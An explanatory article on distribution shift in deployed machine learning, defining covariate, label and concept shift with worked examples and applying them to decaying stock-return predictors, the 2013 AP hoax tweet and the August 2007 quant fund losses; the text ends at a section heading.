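# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning: failures in markets, medicine and driving

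## What distribution shift is and how its three kinds differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a machine learning model and the data that the model receives in use. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Developers adjust the function's internal numbers until its outputs match those in a large collection of examples, so its later outputs depend on what those examples were like. If later cases come from a different hospital, season or market, the outputs may be less accurate, but the model will usually produce them in the same format and with the same apparent confidence as before.

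Some shift is nearly universal. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), the first book on the subject, gives the example of a spam filter that took a few years to build, while spam kept changing. Many shifts are harmless, but the harmful ones call for different responses, so the definitions below are meant to be exact about what can change.

### What a test score measures

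Supervised learning starts with examples, each pairing an input with its correct answer, called the label. For a pedestrian detector, the inputs are camera images, and people have labeled each one as containing a pedestrian or not. A loss function gives each of the model's outputs a penalty based on how far it is from the label. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average penalty over the examples as small as possible.

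A large enough model can get a low average on those same examples just by memorising them, so developers hold some back. With 100,000 labelled images, they might train on 90,000 and test the finished model on the other 10,000. If it gets 195 of these wrong, its test error is 1.95%.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the empirical risk, the average loss over the examples at hand, from the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution that produced them. When a finished model is tested on fresh, independent examples, its empirical risk approaches its true risk as the number of examples grows. With 10,000 held-out images and an error near 2%, chance alone will rarely move the estimate by more than about 0.3 percentage points. So if next month's images come from the same distribution as those 10,000, the model will get about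 2% of them wrong.

Developers commonly shuffle their data before splitting it into training and test sets, so both sets are samples of the same past. A good score on such a test set is therefore no evidence that the model will perform well after a shift.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a mismatch between two sets of model parameters. Training finds the set with the lowest expected loss on the training data, but the model's owner wants the set with the lowest expected loss in use, which is generally different. The paper's subject is traffic lights, where a controller trained at an intersection with mostly north-south traffic will cause longer queues at one with mostly east-west traffic.

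The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and correct answers occur in the data used to train the model. The deployment distribution is the corresponding set of probabilities for the cases the model receives in use. Research papers often call the deployment distribution the "test distribution", which can be confused with the distribution of the held-out part of the original data.

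### Two ways to split one distribution

Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, for instance of an image that is dark and contains a pedestrian. Probability theory allows two ways of building it from simpler parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". The share of images that are dark and contain a pedestrian equals the share of images that are dark multiplied by the share of dark images that contain a pedestrian. It also equals the share of images that contain a pedestrian multiplied by the share of pedestrian images that are dark.

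Distribution shift is any change in P(X,Y) between training and deployment. A product cannot change unless one of its factors does, so the factors offer a natural way of sorting shifts. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, uses exactly this scheme:

- **Covariate shift**: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The mix of inputs is new, but the right answer for any given input is what it always was. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
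- **Label shift**: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Some answers have become more common, but the inputs typical of each answer have not changed.
- **Concept shift**: P(Y|X) changes. The same input now has a different right answer, or the same answers with different probabilities. When this happens gradually, people call it concept drift.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* also requires that P(X) stay the same in concept shift. Tamang and colleagues leave out that condition, which makes their definition more useful in practice, because events that change the right answers tend to change the inputs too.

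The algebra holds for any data, so predicting which factor will stay the same requires knowing what causes what. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, sort problems by the direction of cause. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so cause runs from answer to input. A disease produces a cough by the same biology however many people have it, so P(X|Y) can stay the same during an epidemic. In credit card fraud, they argue, the customer's behaviour determines whether fraud has taken place, so cause runs from input to answer and P(Y|X) is the stable factor. They restrict the term covariate shift to problems like fraud, and label shift to problems like diagnosis. The fraud example is debatable, because a thief using a stolen card can also be the cause of the odd purchases. Newer definitions mostly drop the restriction, but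 asking about causes is still the best way to guess which factor will stay the same.

### Covariate shift: a pedestrian detector at night

Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 1% of day images and 20% of night images. In the training data, and so in the held-out test, 95% of the images come from daytime. The test error is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 0.95% + 1.00% = 1.95%

The company then installs the detector in cars that take half their images at night:

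0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 0.5% + 10% = 10.5%

The error has risen more than fivefold only because the mix of images has changed. The model is the same, and so are its error rates by day and by night. The right answers are also the same, since a person crossing an unlit road is still a pedestrian. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains covariate shift with nearly the same case, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night, where contrast and brightness differ.

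The original test could have revealed this weakness, because the 5% of images taken at night accounted for more than half of the errors, 1.00 of the 1.95 points, but the single average hid this. Covariate shift can also reduce error, which would fall to 1% if the fleet drove only by day. The 10.5% figure assumes that the new night images resemble the old ones. A 10,000-image test with 5% at night contains only 500 night images. If those show lit city streets and the cars then drive on country roads, the 20% error rate measured on them is also unreliable.

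In the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of a model that estimates the risk of lung cancer in five years' time from a person's recent smoking habits. If a public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, the prediction for someone whose own habits have not changed should stay the same, because other people's habits are irrelevant to it (setting aside passive smoking, as Storkey does). A model that had P(Y|X) right for every input would remain the best possible model under any covariate shift.

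The damage comes from cases the model handles poorly, which had little effect on training because they were rare. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. No line fits the whole curve, and the best one depends on where most of the points lie, so when the points move along the curve, the old line fits badly. One family of remedies therefore gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new cases.

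### Label shift and concept shift

Label shift makes even a model that was perfect before the shift go wrong. Suppose a clinic uses a model to estimate how likely a patient is to have an infection, with a cough as the only input. A cough occurs in 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. At first, 5% of patients have the infection. Infected patients who cough then make up 4% of all patients, and uninfected patients who cough make up 9.5%, so the probability that a coughing patient is infected is 4/13.5, or about 30%.

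Now an epidemic raises the infected share of patients to 30%. Infected patients cough as often as before. But infected coughers now make up 24% of all patients and uninfected coughers 7%, so the probability that a patient with a cough is infected is 24/31, or about 77%. A model that was exactly right in training still puts that probability at 30%, which is now far too low. If the clinic knows the new infection rate, it can correct the estimate with simple arithmetic.

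*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) illustrates concept shift with the question "Which team does Messi play for?" A language model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has become Inter Miami. The wording of the question is the same, and people may ask it as often as before. Tastes can change in the same way. Taschin and colleagues give the example of a film recommendation model that may have learned its users' preferences while Westerns were still popular.

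*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates concept drift as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which is what a supervised model estimates. Moreno-Torres and colleagues agree. Reweighting old examples does not help when their labels reflect the old relationship between X and Y, so someone has to collect new labeled examples.

Whether a change counts as concept shift depends partly on what the inputs include. If the Messi question includes a date, its answer never changes. The concept shift then becomes a covariate shift, because the model receives dates later than any in its training data. Much concept shift similarly comes from a change in something relevant that was not included as an input. For example, the traffic controllers that Taschin and colleagues study receive the lengths of the queues at an intersection, but identical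 queues can develop very differently over the next few minutes if more cars are on their way.

### Why real shifts mix the kinds

More than one kind of shift can occur at once. At night, images are darker and fewer pedestrians are out, so pedestrians are both harder to see and rarer. Even in the clinic example, which was a pure label shift by construction, both P(X) and P(Y|X) changed. The share of patients with a cough, P(X), rose from 13.5% to 31%, and the share of those patients who had the disease, P(Y|X), rose from 30% to 77%. An analyst who looked at only one of these numbers could have reported any of the three kinds of shift. The example is a label shift because P(X|Y), the frequency of coughs among patients with and without the disease, stayed fixed. In practice, analysts usually have to assume that it did.

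Hodge and colleagues list ordinary operational changes that can produce several kinds of shift at once. For example, a hospital robot that used to deal with staff may start dealing with patients, or a self-driving car may have to take the tunnel under a river because the bridge is closed. Spammers and network intruders study the filters that stop them and change their behaviour to get through. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that this can introduce any kind of shift. Using a model, or many similar models, can also change the data it later receives, which is called self-induced shift.

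Distribution shift can occur even when nothing in the world changes. A lender learns whether borrowers default only for the applicants it approved, so the data used to train its model differs from the full population of applicants from the first day of use. The kind of shift depends on how the selection worked. Moreno-Torres and colleagues show that selection by the inputs alone can produce covariate shift, selection by the answer alone can produce label shift, and selection by both can produce any of the three kinds.

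They also consider the case where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, and in 2012 they judged it rarer than the pure kinds and "impossible to solve". They offer no count to show that it is rarer, which is hard to believe given the examples above. They are right that it is impossible in a limited sense, because if the new situation need not resemble the old one in any way, nothing can be learned about it from the old examples. Fresh labelled examples remove the difficulty, but collecting them takes time and money.

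### What the inputs cannot reveal

The operator of a model sees its inputs immediately but learns the right answers late or never. A house may sell months after the model estimates its price, and a patient sent home from the hospital may not come back. The obvious way to monitor the model is therefore to watch its inputs for changes. But if the relationship between inputs and right answers changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no statistical test on the inputs alone can detect it.

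In a pure concept shift, P(X) does not change, so anything calculated from the inputs alone has the same distribution before and after the shift. This includes averages, correlations, the output of any detector, and the model's own answers and confidence scores. A language model that answers "Paris Saint-Germain" will do so as often and as confidently after the transfer as before. Detecting the error requires correct answers from an outside source.

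Even when the inputs change, they may not show what the change means. In the clinic example, the share of patients with a cough rose from 13.5% to 31%. An epidemic would explain the rise, and a cough would then mean infection with probability 77%. But the share would also reach 31% if 5% of patients were still infected and a bad pollen season made 28% of the uninfected patients cough instead of 10%. A cough would then mean infection with probability 4/31, about 13%, which is lower than before. The inputs are identical in both cases, but the model's estimate should go up in the first and down in the second. The clinic has to test some patients to find out which case it faces.

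### Inputs from outside the training range

The inputs discussed so far are all of a kind that occurred in training, if only rarely. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike anything common in the training data. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) distinguishes interpolation, where the new input resembles the training examples, from extrapolation, where it does not. For example, a model fitted to a wave-shaped curve on a limited stretch of the horizontal axis follows the wave inside that stretch but departs from it outside. Valdenegro-Toro regards failure under extrapolation as almost certain. This is a little strong, since a straight line fitted to a straight relation will extrapolate well. But the training data cannot show whether the relation continues in the same way beyond them.

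An input can lie outside the training data even though the makers promised that the system would handle it. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is approved to drive. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for European roads. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's domain, but a rare European sign is inside it, and the model may never have learned that sign because only a handful of training images show it.

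Concept shift is also not well defined for inputs that never occur in training, as Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The usual measure takes the difference between the right answer under the training distribution and the right answer under the deployment distribution, and averages it over the inputs that occur in deployment. But a conditional probability such as P(Y|X) has a fixed value only where X can occur. If the training data contain no night images, the training distribution does not determine the probability of a pedestrian given a night image, so it does not determine the average either. The claim that no right answer changed at night relies on knowledge of pedestrians that is not in the data.

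Chen and Xia repair the older definition using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. They pair deployment inputs with training inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, then measure how much the right answers differ between partners. A small extra term makes the pairing unique. When the two input distributions coincide and that term is zero, the result agrees with the older definition. Both shifts can then be estimated from labelled samples, and Chen and Xia use them to put an upper limit on the error in deployment.

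The new measure can report concept shift when the rule hasn't changed. Suppose the right answer always equals the input, in both training and deployment, and that all training inputs are 0 while all deployment inputs are 1. The measure pairs 0 with 1 and gives a concept shift of 1. It tests whether neighbouring inputs have similar answers, which can be checked from data, instead of whether the rule itself changed. Data can't settle that second question outside the training range.

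### Where the terms came from, and where they still conflict

Statisticians knew about the problem long before machine learning researchers took it up, mostly as selection bias. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in the title of a 2000 paper. In a comment at the end of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, he recalls that the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari asked him at a Tokyo workshop why it had that name. Shimodaira answered that he had invented the term for the title, and concluded from the question that it had failed to make the context clear. The book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop, supplied the general term "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution.

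Three years later Moreno-Torres and colleagues surveyed the vocabulary and found it inconsistent. Researchers were using "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points" for the same basic thing. Of the definitions of covariate shift that the team collected, several required P(Y|X) to stay the same and one, from an earlier paper by a member of the team, required it to change. They proposed the definitions that most people now use, with "concept shift" replacing "concept drift" for consistency and "prior probability shift" for what is now called label shift.

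Label shift is still in disorder. Yang and colleagues define it in the standard way, with P(X|Y) fixed. Taschin and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Valdenegro-Toro holds P(X) fixed instead. These are three different things, and Bayes' rule shows why:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

When there are two possible answers and P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, P(Y|X) must change for every input that can occur with both answers. In the clinic, the odds of infection for a patient who coughs are the overall odds multiplied by how many times likelier a cough is with the infection than without it, which is 80/10, or 8. The overall odds rose from 5:95 to 30:70, so the odds for a coughing patient rose from 40:95 to 240:70, which are the 30% and 77% from before. P(Y|X) can stay fixed for all inputs only if each input determines its answer with certainty.

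The other two versions describe covariate shift and concept shift. The overall frequency P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all the inputs, weighted by how common each one is. Taschin and colleagues' definition holds P(Y|X) fixed, so P(Y) can change only if the weights P(X) change, which is a covariate shift. In Valdenegro-Toro's definition, P(X) is fixed and the change in P(Y) must come from P(Y|X), which makes it a concept shift. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor who believed that P(Y|X) stays the same when a disease becomes more or less common would leave the clinic's model alone and read a 77% risk as 30%.

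The 2012 survey by Moreno-Torres and colleagues defines prior probability shift inconsistently. Its formal definition holds P(X|Y) fixed, but its concluding summary holds P(Y|X) fixed, which may be where some later writers got the wrong definition. The survey also illustrates covariate shift with an example in which the best possible dividing line between two classes moves. That cannot happen while P(Y|X) stays the same, because the best prediction for each input depends only on P(Y|X).

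A change in P(Y) is also sometimes confused with the arrival of classes that did not exist in training. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" for a change in P(Y) and ties it closely to unseen classes. Hodge and colleagues give the standard formula for label shift beside a drawing in which a new class appears. The formula does not cover that case, because a class that never occurred in training has no P(X|Y) to hold fixed. Chen and Xia found the same gap for inputs.

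### When shift explains a failure

Deployed models fail for many reasons, and distribution shift is a convenient explanation because it lets people blame circumstances. Before accepting it, an investigator should ask what changed in the world, what changed in the system, and whether the model would have worked if the world had stayed as it was during training.

An answer about the world should specify an event, a date and a factor, as in "from March the cars took half their images at night". An answer like "conditions were unusual" is too vague.

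The question about the system covers sensors, software, alarm thresholds and the people who act on the output. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. This mismatch changes the distribution of the inputs even though the weather is the same. They list it under covariate shift, but P(Y|X) has changed too, because a reading of 30 now corresponds to different weather. The example meets the formal definition of a shift, but it is more useful to describe it as a units error.

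Whether the model would have worked in an unchanged world is the hardest question to answer and usually the most informative. The best evidence is the model's performance on fresh cases from the original conditions. The pedestrian detector would have worked. With 95% of images from daytime, its error would have stayed near 1.95%, so the change in the mix of day and night images explains the rise to 10.5%. But if copies of training images had slipped into the held-out test and the true error had been 10% all along, the detector would never have worked, and shift would not explain its errors. If the company had instead trained the detector on day images alone and sold it for use at night, there would have been a covariate shift from the first night, caused by the company's choice of data and not by any change in the world or the system after the sale.

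## Trading signals that stop working

A trading signal is a measurable feature of a security that traders use to predict its return. Researchers have published hundreds of them, and because prices are public, anyone can check how a signal did after its discovery. Most did worse than in the original tests. Distribution shift may explain part of this decline, but some signals did worse only because the original tests had overstated how good they were.

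### From features to a backtest

A typical model takes what is known about a company at the end of a month and forecasts the return on its shares over the next month. The inputs might be the company's size, the ratio of its accounting value to its market value, and its momentum, meaning how much the share price has risen over the past year. In the simplest model, the forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs:

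forecast = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Training chooses the weights b that would have given the smallest squared errors in the past. The model estimates the average return of shares with given features, and its forecast isn't expected to be right for any one share. Concept shift here means that the average return for the same features changes.

A backtest applies the model to old data. For example, a program might rank all shares in January 1990 by the model's forecasts, using only figures available at the time. It then subtracts the February return of the bottom fifth from that of the top fifth. A trader could have earned this difference, before costs, by buying the top fifth and selling the bottom fifth short (selling borrowed shares, which pays off if they fall). Repeating this for every later month gives an average monthly return. The t-statistic is this average divided by its standard error,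 the typical size of the error due to chance, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more.

### Weak signals and short histories

Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, explain why machine learning is harder to apply to returns than to photographs. All three work at AQR, a fund manager that trades on such models. They write that a typical share returns about 5% a year more than cash, with an annual standard deviation of nearly 40%. With those numbers, the average return of a single share would need 256 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

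Pooling thousands of shares helps less than it seems to, because they tend to rise and fall together. Forecasting further ahead strengthens the signal but leaves fewer separate periods to test it on. In US data from 1926 to 2018, a well-known price-earnings ratio explained 0.5% of the variation in the market's return over the next month and 29.6% over the next five years, but the data contain only about 19 separate five-year periods. A fund has to wait for new market data, whereas a carmaker can collect more data by driving its cars another 100,000 miles.

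Trading signals can also stop working because traders act on them. Traders who can predict that a share will rise buy it, which pushes up the price until the prediction is no longer profitable. Israel and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where cats do not turn into dogs once an algorithm has learned to recognise cats.

### Why overfitting is not shift

With so much noise, a worthless rule can easily pass a backtest by luck. Someone who tests 1,000 worthless rules should expect about 23 of them to have a t-statistic above 2. If that person trades the best one, the profit will vanish, although nothing in the market has changed. Choosing a rule because it fits the noise in past data is overfitting. Holding back some years for a final test helps only if the researcher uses them once, because a researcher who makes fifty attempts to do well on those years is using them as training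 data.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which here is the distribution of returns for given features. It occurs when traders exploit a real pattern until it disappears, and it is self-induced because trading on the signal causes it. An overfitted rule fails without any such change, because the backtest estimated P(Y|X) wrongly.

A trader can't easily tell a signal whose underlying relation has changed from one that only fit past data by luck, because in both cases a good record is followed by a poor one. Newer data can help if the relation has changed, but a trader who keeps searching it in the same way will keep finding lucky rules.

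### What happened to 97 published predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, estimated the two effects separately. They collected 97 predictors from 80 academic studies and rebuilt each one as a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares at one extreme of the predictor and sells short the fifth at the other. They then compared the portfolios' returns across three periods: the years the original study used, the gap between the end of those years and publication (56 months on average), and the time after publication.

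If a predictor's record was due to luck, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end, even before the paper is published. Trading that exploits the predictor should increase mostly after publication. So the drop in returns between the end of the data and publication measures statistical bias, and any further drop measures the effect of publication.

The average predictor earned 0.582% a month in the original data. Its return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of that data and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since some traders would have seen drafts. They treat the difference between the two declines, 32%, as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

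The 32% is a share of the original, possibly inflated return. If bias accounts for the whole first drop, the true return before publication was 0.432%, and it fell 43%, to 0.245%. If there was no bias, the true return fell 58%. So by these estimates, the real relation between the features and returns weakened by roughly half.

Several other results point to traders as the cause. After publication, short sellers concentrated more on the shares that were overpriced according to the predictor, and the gap in short selling between the two sides of the portfolio roughly tripled. Predictors that were cheap to trade on had lower returns after publication than expensive ones. A newly published predictor's returns also began to rise and fall with those of other published predictors, as expected if the same funds were now trading them all. (Such crowding is dangerous, since one fund's forced sales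 can hurt the others.) A return that merely compensates investors for risk should have survived publication, because the risk would still be there.

The split between bias and competition is less certain than the totals. Returns stayed about as high as before for the first twelve months after the original data ended, whereas a drop due to luck should have appeared immediately. This suggests that early traders caused some of the first drop, though McLean and Pontiff warn that results over such short periods are noisy. But trading was also getting cheaper throughout, which would have reduced these returns even without publication. When McLean and Pontiff compare each predictor only with others in the same month, the total decline is still 53%, but the part that appears only after publication shrinks from 0.19 to 0.13 percentage points. Any decline caused by cheaper trading is also concept shift,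 because cheaper trading changes P(Y|X) too.

A trader could not have detected the decline from the inputs, which do not reveal a pure concept shift, and could have detected it from returns only very slowly. A predictor with the average return and t-statistic in this study moves by about 3 percentage points in a typical month. At two standard errors, distinguishing a decline of 0.337 points from bad luck would take about 300 months. McLean and Pontiff could detect the decline only because they averaged over 97 predictors.

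### The same predictors after 2005

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, bring the story closer to the present with about 200 published predictors. They split the data at the end of 2005, and also separate out the larger companies that make up 90% of the stock market's value. The figures are median monthly returns before trading costs:

| | All shares | Larger companies |
|---|---|---|
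| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Trading costs would wipe out the 0.07%. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that replacing shares as often as these portfolios do would cost about 0.20% a month, even with a modest gap between buying and selling prices.

They conclude that the predictors were real and that traders have competed the returns away. Their table alone can't establish this, because many of the original studies used data from before 2006. The top row therefore includes years when luck helped the predictors look good enough to publish, and the fall from 0.48% to 0.19% combines the loss of that luck with real change. McLean and Pontiff's gap period separates the two effects.

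A signal can also earn less than it did in its backtest without any change over time, because the fund trades a different mix of companies. Even before 2006, a predictor tested on all shares earned about half as much among the larger companies that a big fund can trade. This is a covariate shift present from the first day, as when a detector trained on daytime images is sold for use at night.

Chen and Welch also test whether the best survivors might be lucky. If every predictor were equally worthless, their t-statistics would still differ by chance, with a variance of 1. Among larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so only 1 − 1/1.09, or about 8%, of it reflects real differences between predictors. Chen and Welch therefore shrink each return towards zero, which reduces the best one from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. When they shrink the returns towards the group's average instead,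 the best one falls to 0.13%. The test shows that the predictors barely differ from each other, but it doesn't show that their average return is zero.

### Machine-learned forecasts

Combining many weak predictors might work better than trading on each alone. The best-known test is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018; journal version 2020), which used data on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. Each model had 920 inputs: 94 company characteristics, the same characteristics multiplied by each of eight measures of the economy, and 74 industry labels. Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained the models on the first 18 years, chose settings on the next 12 and tested on the last 30, retraining every year on a growing set of past data.

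Out-of-sample R² is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the squared error compared with always predicting zero. A weighted sum of all 920 inputs scored −3.46%, much worse than predicting zero, because it had fitted noise. With only three inputs it scored 0.16%. The best neural network scored 0.40%, and adding layers beyond the third lowered the score.

The small edge implied by a score of 0.40% adds up over thousands of shares. A portfolio based on neural network forecasts had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above cash divided by volatility) of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-input model.

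The models were tested on years they had not seen, which rules out the simplest kind of overfitting but not hindsight in the choice of inputs. The 94 characteristics follow a list from a 2017 paper, and the test begins in 1987, when researchers had yet to discover many of them. The finance researcher Yan calls this look-ahead bias in Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?*. Yan's team instead let models search more than 18,000 signals built from financial statements, with nothing to indicate which would later become famous. The models still made money, but far less than earlier studies had reported. Israel and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 study, add that the study's returns are before trading costs and that better models tend to earn their extra profit from the shares that cost most to trade.

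An average over 30 years also hides any decline within that period. Olson, Nusair and Galariotis (2026) looked for a decline in profits from forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the newsletter harbourfrontquant, in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for S&P 500 Return Prediction*, they found profits of around 20% or more from 1970 to 1987, but 5% to 9% from 1988 to 2024, often too little to cover costs. This fits concept shift, but the early profits were available partly because traders in the 1970s did not have today's machine learning methods to capture them.

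### How much history to train on

If relations change, the obvious answer is to retrain on recent data. A rolling window does this by dropping the oldest month whenever a new one arrives. But short windows leave the model with little data, and in a noisy market that is expensive. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, show that the best window depends on the model. They prove that, up to a constant factor, a model's avoidable error is at most

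misfit + sampling error + drift

Misfit is the error that remains because the type of model is too simple. Sampling error comes from having limited data and is larger for flexible models. Drift, which includes both concept shift and covariate shift, is the largest difference between today's distribution and that of any month in the training window. A longer window reduces sampling error but increases drift.

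One of their examples compares a straight-line model with a flexible one when the true relation is slightly curved and its slope drifts. With one observation a month and a window of k months, sampling error is about 1/k for the line and 1/k^(2/3) for the flexible model, and drift is k times the monthly change. Setting all constants to 1 and the line's misfit to 0.06 gives the following best windows:

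| Monthly change | Model | Best window | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Straight line | 10 months | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | Flexible | 12 months | 0.31 |
| 0.0001 | Straight line | 100 months | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | Flexible | 197 months | 0.05 |

When the relation between signals and returns changes quickly, a simpler model predicts better than a flexible one, because the flexible model needs more data than is available before the older data become outdated. Capponi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid the prediction error that drift causes.

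A trader does not know the rate of change, but one procedure estimates it. It trains many candidate models, on windows from one month to the entire history, and compares them in pairs on days held back from training. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look. If the long-period and recent comparisons differ by more than chance would explain, the procedure treats the older months as stale and favours a shorter period.

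They tested it on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, and it had an out-of-sample R² of 0.049. Judging the candidates on all available history scored 0.043, and judging them on only the latest 32 months scored 0.022. Over the whole period, discarding old data did more harm than keeping it. Adapting gave a small gain, but the inputs include the same 94 characteristics, with the same benefit of hindsight.

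Capponi and colleagues put most weight on recessions, especially the one in 1990, when their procedure scored 0.027 and the full history scored −0.031. That result can't show much about decades of outdated data, because their data begin in September 1987 and they date the recession from June to October 1990, so the full history was then only 33 to 37 months long. The 32-month window, which scored 0.009, left out at most the five oldest months, one of which contained the crash of October 1987. The comparison does show that a few unusual months can spoil a choice of model. In the 2008 crisis, with 20 years of history available, the procedure scored 0.041 and the full history 0.039.

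Retraining also can't bring back a profit that competitors have taken. At best, the model learns to stop relying on the signal.

### The Associated Press hoax of April 2013

Even monthly retraining doesn't help with a change that lasts a few minutes. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, according to KQED, hackers posted a message on the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,699 to 14,555, according to International Business Times. The S&P 500 fell 0.93%, a loss Reuters valued at $136.5 billion. The agency and the White House denied the report, and the Dow was back at its earlier level four minutes after the fall, according to the trade magazine The Trade.

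The hack, the message and the price movements are well documented, but the role of algorithms is mostly inferred. The day after the hack, *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop* (Zarroli, 2013) quoted Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading, who thought high-speed programs were almost certainly responsible because prices had fallen so fast. Two weeks later, *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) stated as fact that a program scanning the news for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" had started the selling, but also reported that regulators had failed to identify the firm or firms behind it. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* described the cause as unclear and noted that human traders had reacted too.

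The speed of the selling is reasonable evidence that computers did much of it, but it does little to show that they had read the message. A few people could have sold first, and programs that follow only prices could then have joined in. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests another possibility, that algorithms rated the message as reliable and so led people to trade on it, though it acknowledges that the full story remains unknown.

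If news-reading programs did start the sell-off, they failed because, as CSET describes it, a reliable signal became unreliable. For a program whose only input was the news agency's messages, that is concept shift, because for a few minutes a report from the agency's account no longer meant that the event had happened. It is less clear that this was a failure of machine learning. A keyword rule need not have been learned from data, and CSET itself calls the algorithms a precursor of machine learning. A model trained on data would have had few or no earlier reports of explosions at the White House to learn from.

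More inputs would have made the change visible. No other reliable source was reporting an explosion, and The Conversation points to the odd capital letter in "Explosions" as a sign of a fake. A program that waited for a second source would not have sold. But if the report had been true, that program would have sold later than its competitors, and firms buy such programs to be first.

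## Quantitative fund losses in August 2007 and in 2026

Funds that trade on the same predictors own many of the same shares, so when one sells quickly, the others lose money. This is probably what happened in the second week of August 2007. Some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, which choose their trades by formula, lost between 5% and 30% in the first half of that month. The S&P 500 rose about 1.5% in the funds' worst week.

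The funds keep their trades secret, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the week from share prices. Research departments at the big investment banks published quick analyses first. Within three months of the losses, Khandani and Lo (2007) made a detailed attempt in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* Both worked at MIT, and Lo was also an officer of a fund management firm.

### Market-neutral portfolios and leverage

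The losses fell mainly on market-neutral funds, which buy their model's top-ranked shares and sell short an equal value of the bottom-ranked ones, as in the usual backtest. If the whole market drops 10%, the gain on the shares sold short roughly offsets the loss on the shares bought, so the fund gains or loses only the difference.

That difference is usually small, and funds enlarge it by borrowing. Leverage is the total value of a fund's positions, both bought and sold short, divided by its own capital. A fund with $25 million of capital that owns $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short has leverage of 8 to 1. If the shares it owns fall 1.5% and the shares it has sold short rise 1.5%, it loses $3 million, or 12% of its capital.

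Khandani and Lo measure returns against only one side of the portfolio. By their measure the same loss is 3%, which they multiply by 4 to get the effect on capital at 8-to-1 leverage.

### The contrarian strategy

Without access to the funds' models, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that researchers had described in 1990. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The amount it puts into share i is

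wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄) / N

where Rᵢ is the share's return yesterday, R̄ is the average return and N is the number of shares. A share that trailed the average by 3 percentage points gets three times as much money as one that trailed it by 1 point. The purchases and short sales add up to zero.

This contrarian strategy makes money when prices bounce back. An investor who wants to sell a lot of shares quickly has to accept a low price, and whoever buys them gains when the price recovers. The strategy loses money when stocks that fell yesterday keep falling, for instance because a large seller needs several days to finish. If the strategy loses heavily across thousands of stocks, that therefore suggests someone is selling off a large portfolio.

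The strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Returns from published predictors decline over time in a similar way. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund would have needed leverage of about 8 to 1. Khandani and Lo had no records of what funds borrowed, so they used this figure in their simulation.

### The week of 6 August 2007

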